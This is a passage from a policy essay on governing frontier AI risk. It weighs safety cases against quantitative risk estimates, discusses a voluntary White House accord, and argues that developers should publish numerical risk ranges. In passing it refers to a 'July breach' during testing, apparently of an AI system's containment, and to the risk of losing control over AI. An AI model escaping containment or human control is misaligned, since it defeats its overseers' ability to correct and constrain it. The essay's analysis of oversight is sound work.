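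These pauses show that a developer can stop work without calculating the risk. But the companies acted after something had gone wrong, and the word "confident" doesn't specify how unlikely another breach had to be. After a comparable event at a reactor, NRC analysts would calculate how close the reactor had come to an accident. No AI developer appears to have published such a calculation for the July breach.

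OpenAI also proposed in September that developers should produce a safety case before they train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. This would move the decision earlier, which matters because the July breach happened during testing, and a review just before release would have come too late. The safety case would also be harder to make, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to predict the model's abilities or show that its containment would hold even if the predictions were wrong.

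Specialists disagree about how much a safety case can establish for AI. Some researchers want developers to argue that the probability of a catastrophe is below an agreed limit for as long as the model is in use. Jackson and colleagues think a quantitative risk model could supply evidence for such an argument, but they don't think a safety case can replace the risk model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies. A safety case can't rule out unknown dangers, so it may create a false sense of safety when developers don't understand a system well. OpenAI's proposal could work without a number, but someone would still have to decide how strong the argument must be.

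On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These rules cover who checks a company's work but set no limit on the risk the company may create. An outside auditor could check whether a developer followed its own policy, but would have no agreed level of risk to judge the result against.

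### Should developers have to state a number now?

Developers already accept some level of risk whenever they train or release a model, but they don't currently have to say what it is. That is a strong reason to require numbers. A limit set in advance would also make it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the analysts found was acceptable. For example, when Anthropic's rating rose from "very low" to "low", nobody outside the company could tell whether it had exceeded a limit, because Anthropic had not published one.

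Koessler and colleagues add that numerical risk estimates would let a developer compare different dangers. A company that estimated the expected deaths from both cyberattacks and biological weapons could see whether it was spending too much on preventing one and too little on the other. Capability thresholds for the two might allow very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. A limit on risk could also stay the same as the technology changed, because it would leave developers free to find better safeguards.

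The argument against a limit is that the estimates aren't good enough to support one. Even for ransomware, SaferAI's range was too wide, and analysts would have less evidence about loss of control over an AI system. As with other PRAs, a developer could choose favourable assumptions to stay below the limit, so a regulator would need enough expertise to check the developer's work and perhaps to make its own estimate. If a law only required developers to attach a probability to "low", they could take one from a table, as NASA's staff did with "remote" before the Challenger accident.

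These are good arguments against making approval depend on a numerical limit today, but weaker ones against requiring developers to publish an estimate with its range, assumptions and the evidence for each step. An honest range might run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, which would be too wide to show whether the risk is below a limit of 1 in 10,000. But a government would learn from it that the developer could not rule out a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, which it would not learn from the word "low". Reviewers such as METR could also dispute the particular assumptions behind the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into several events and asking different people to estimate each one, so that no single assessor can easily steer the total towards the answer the company wants.
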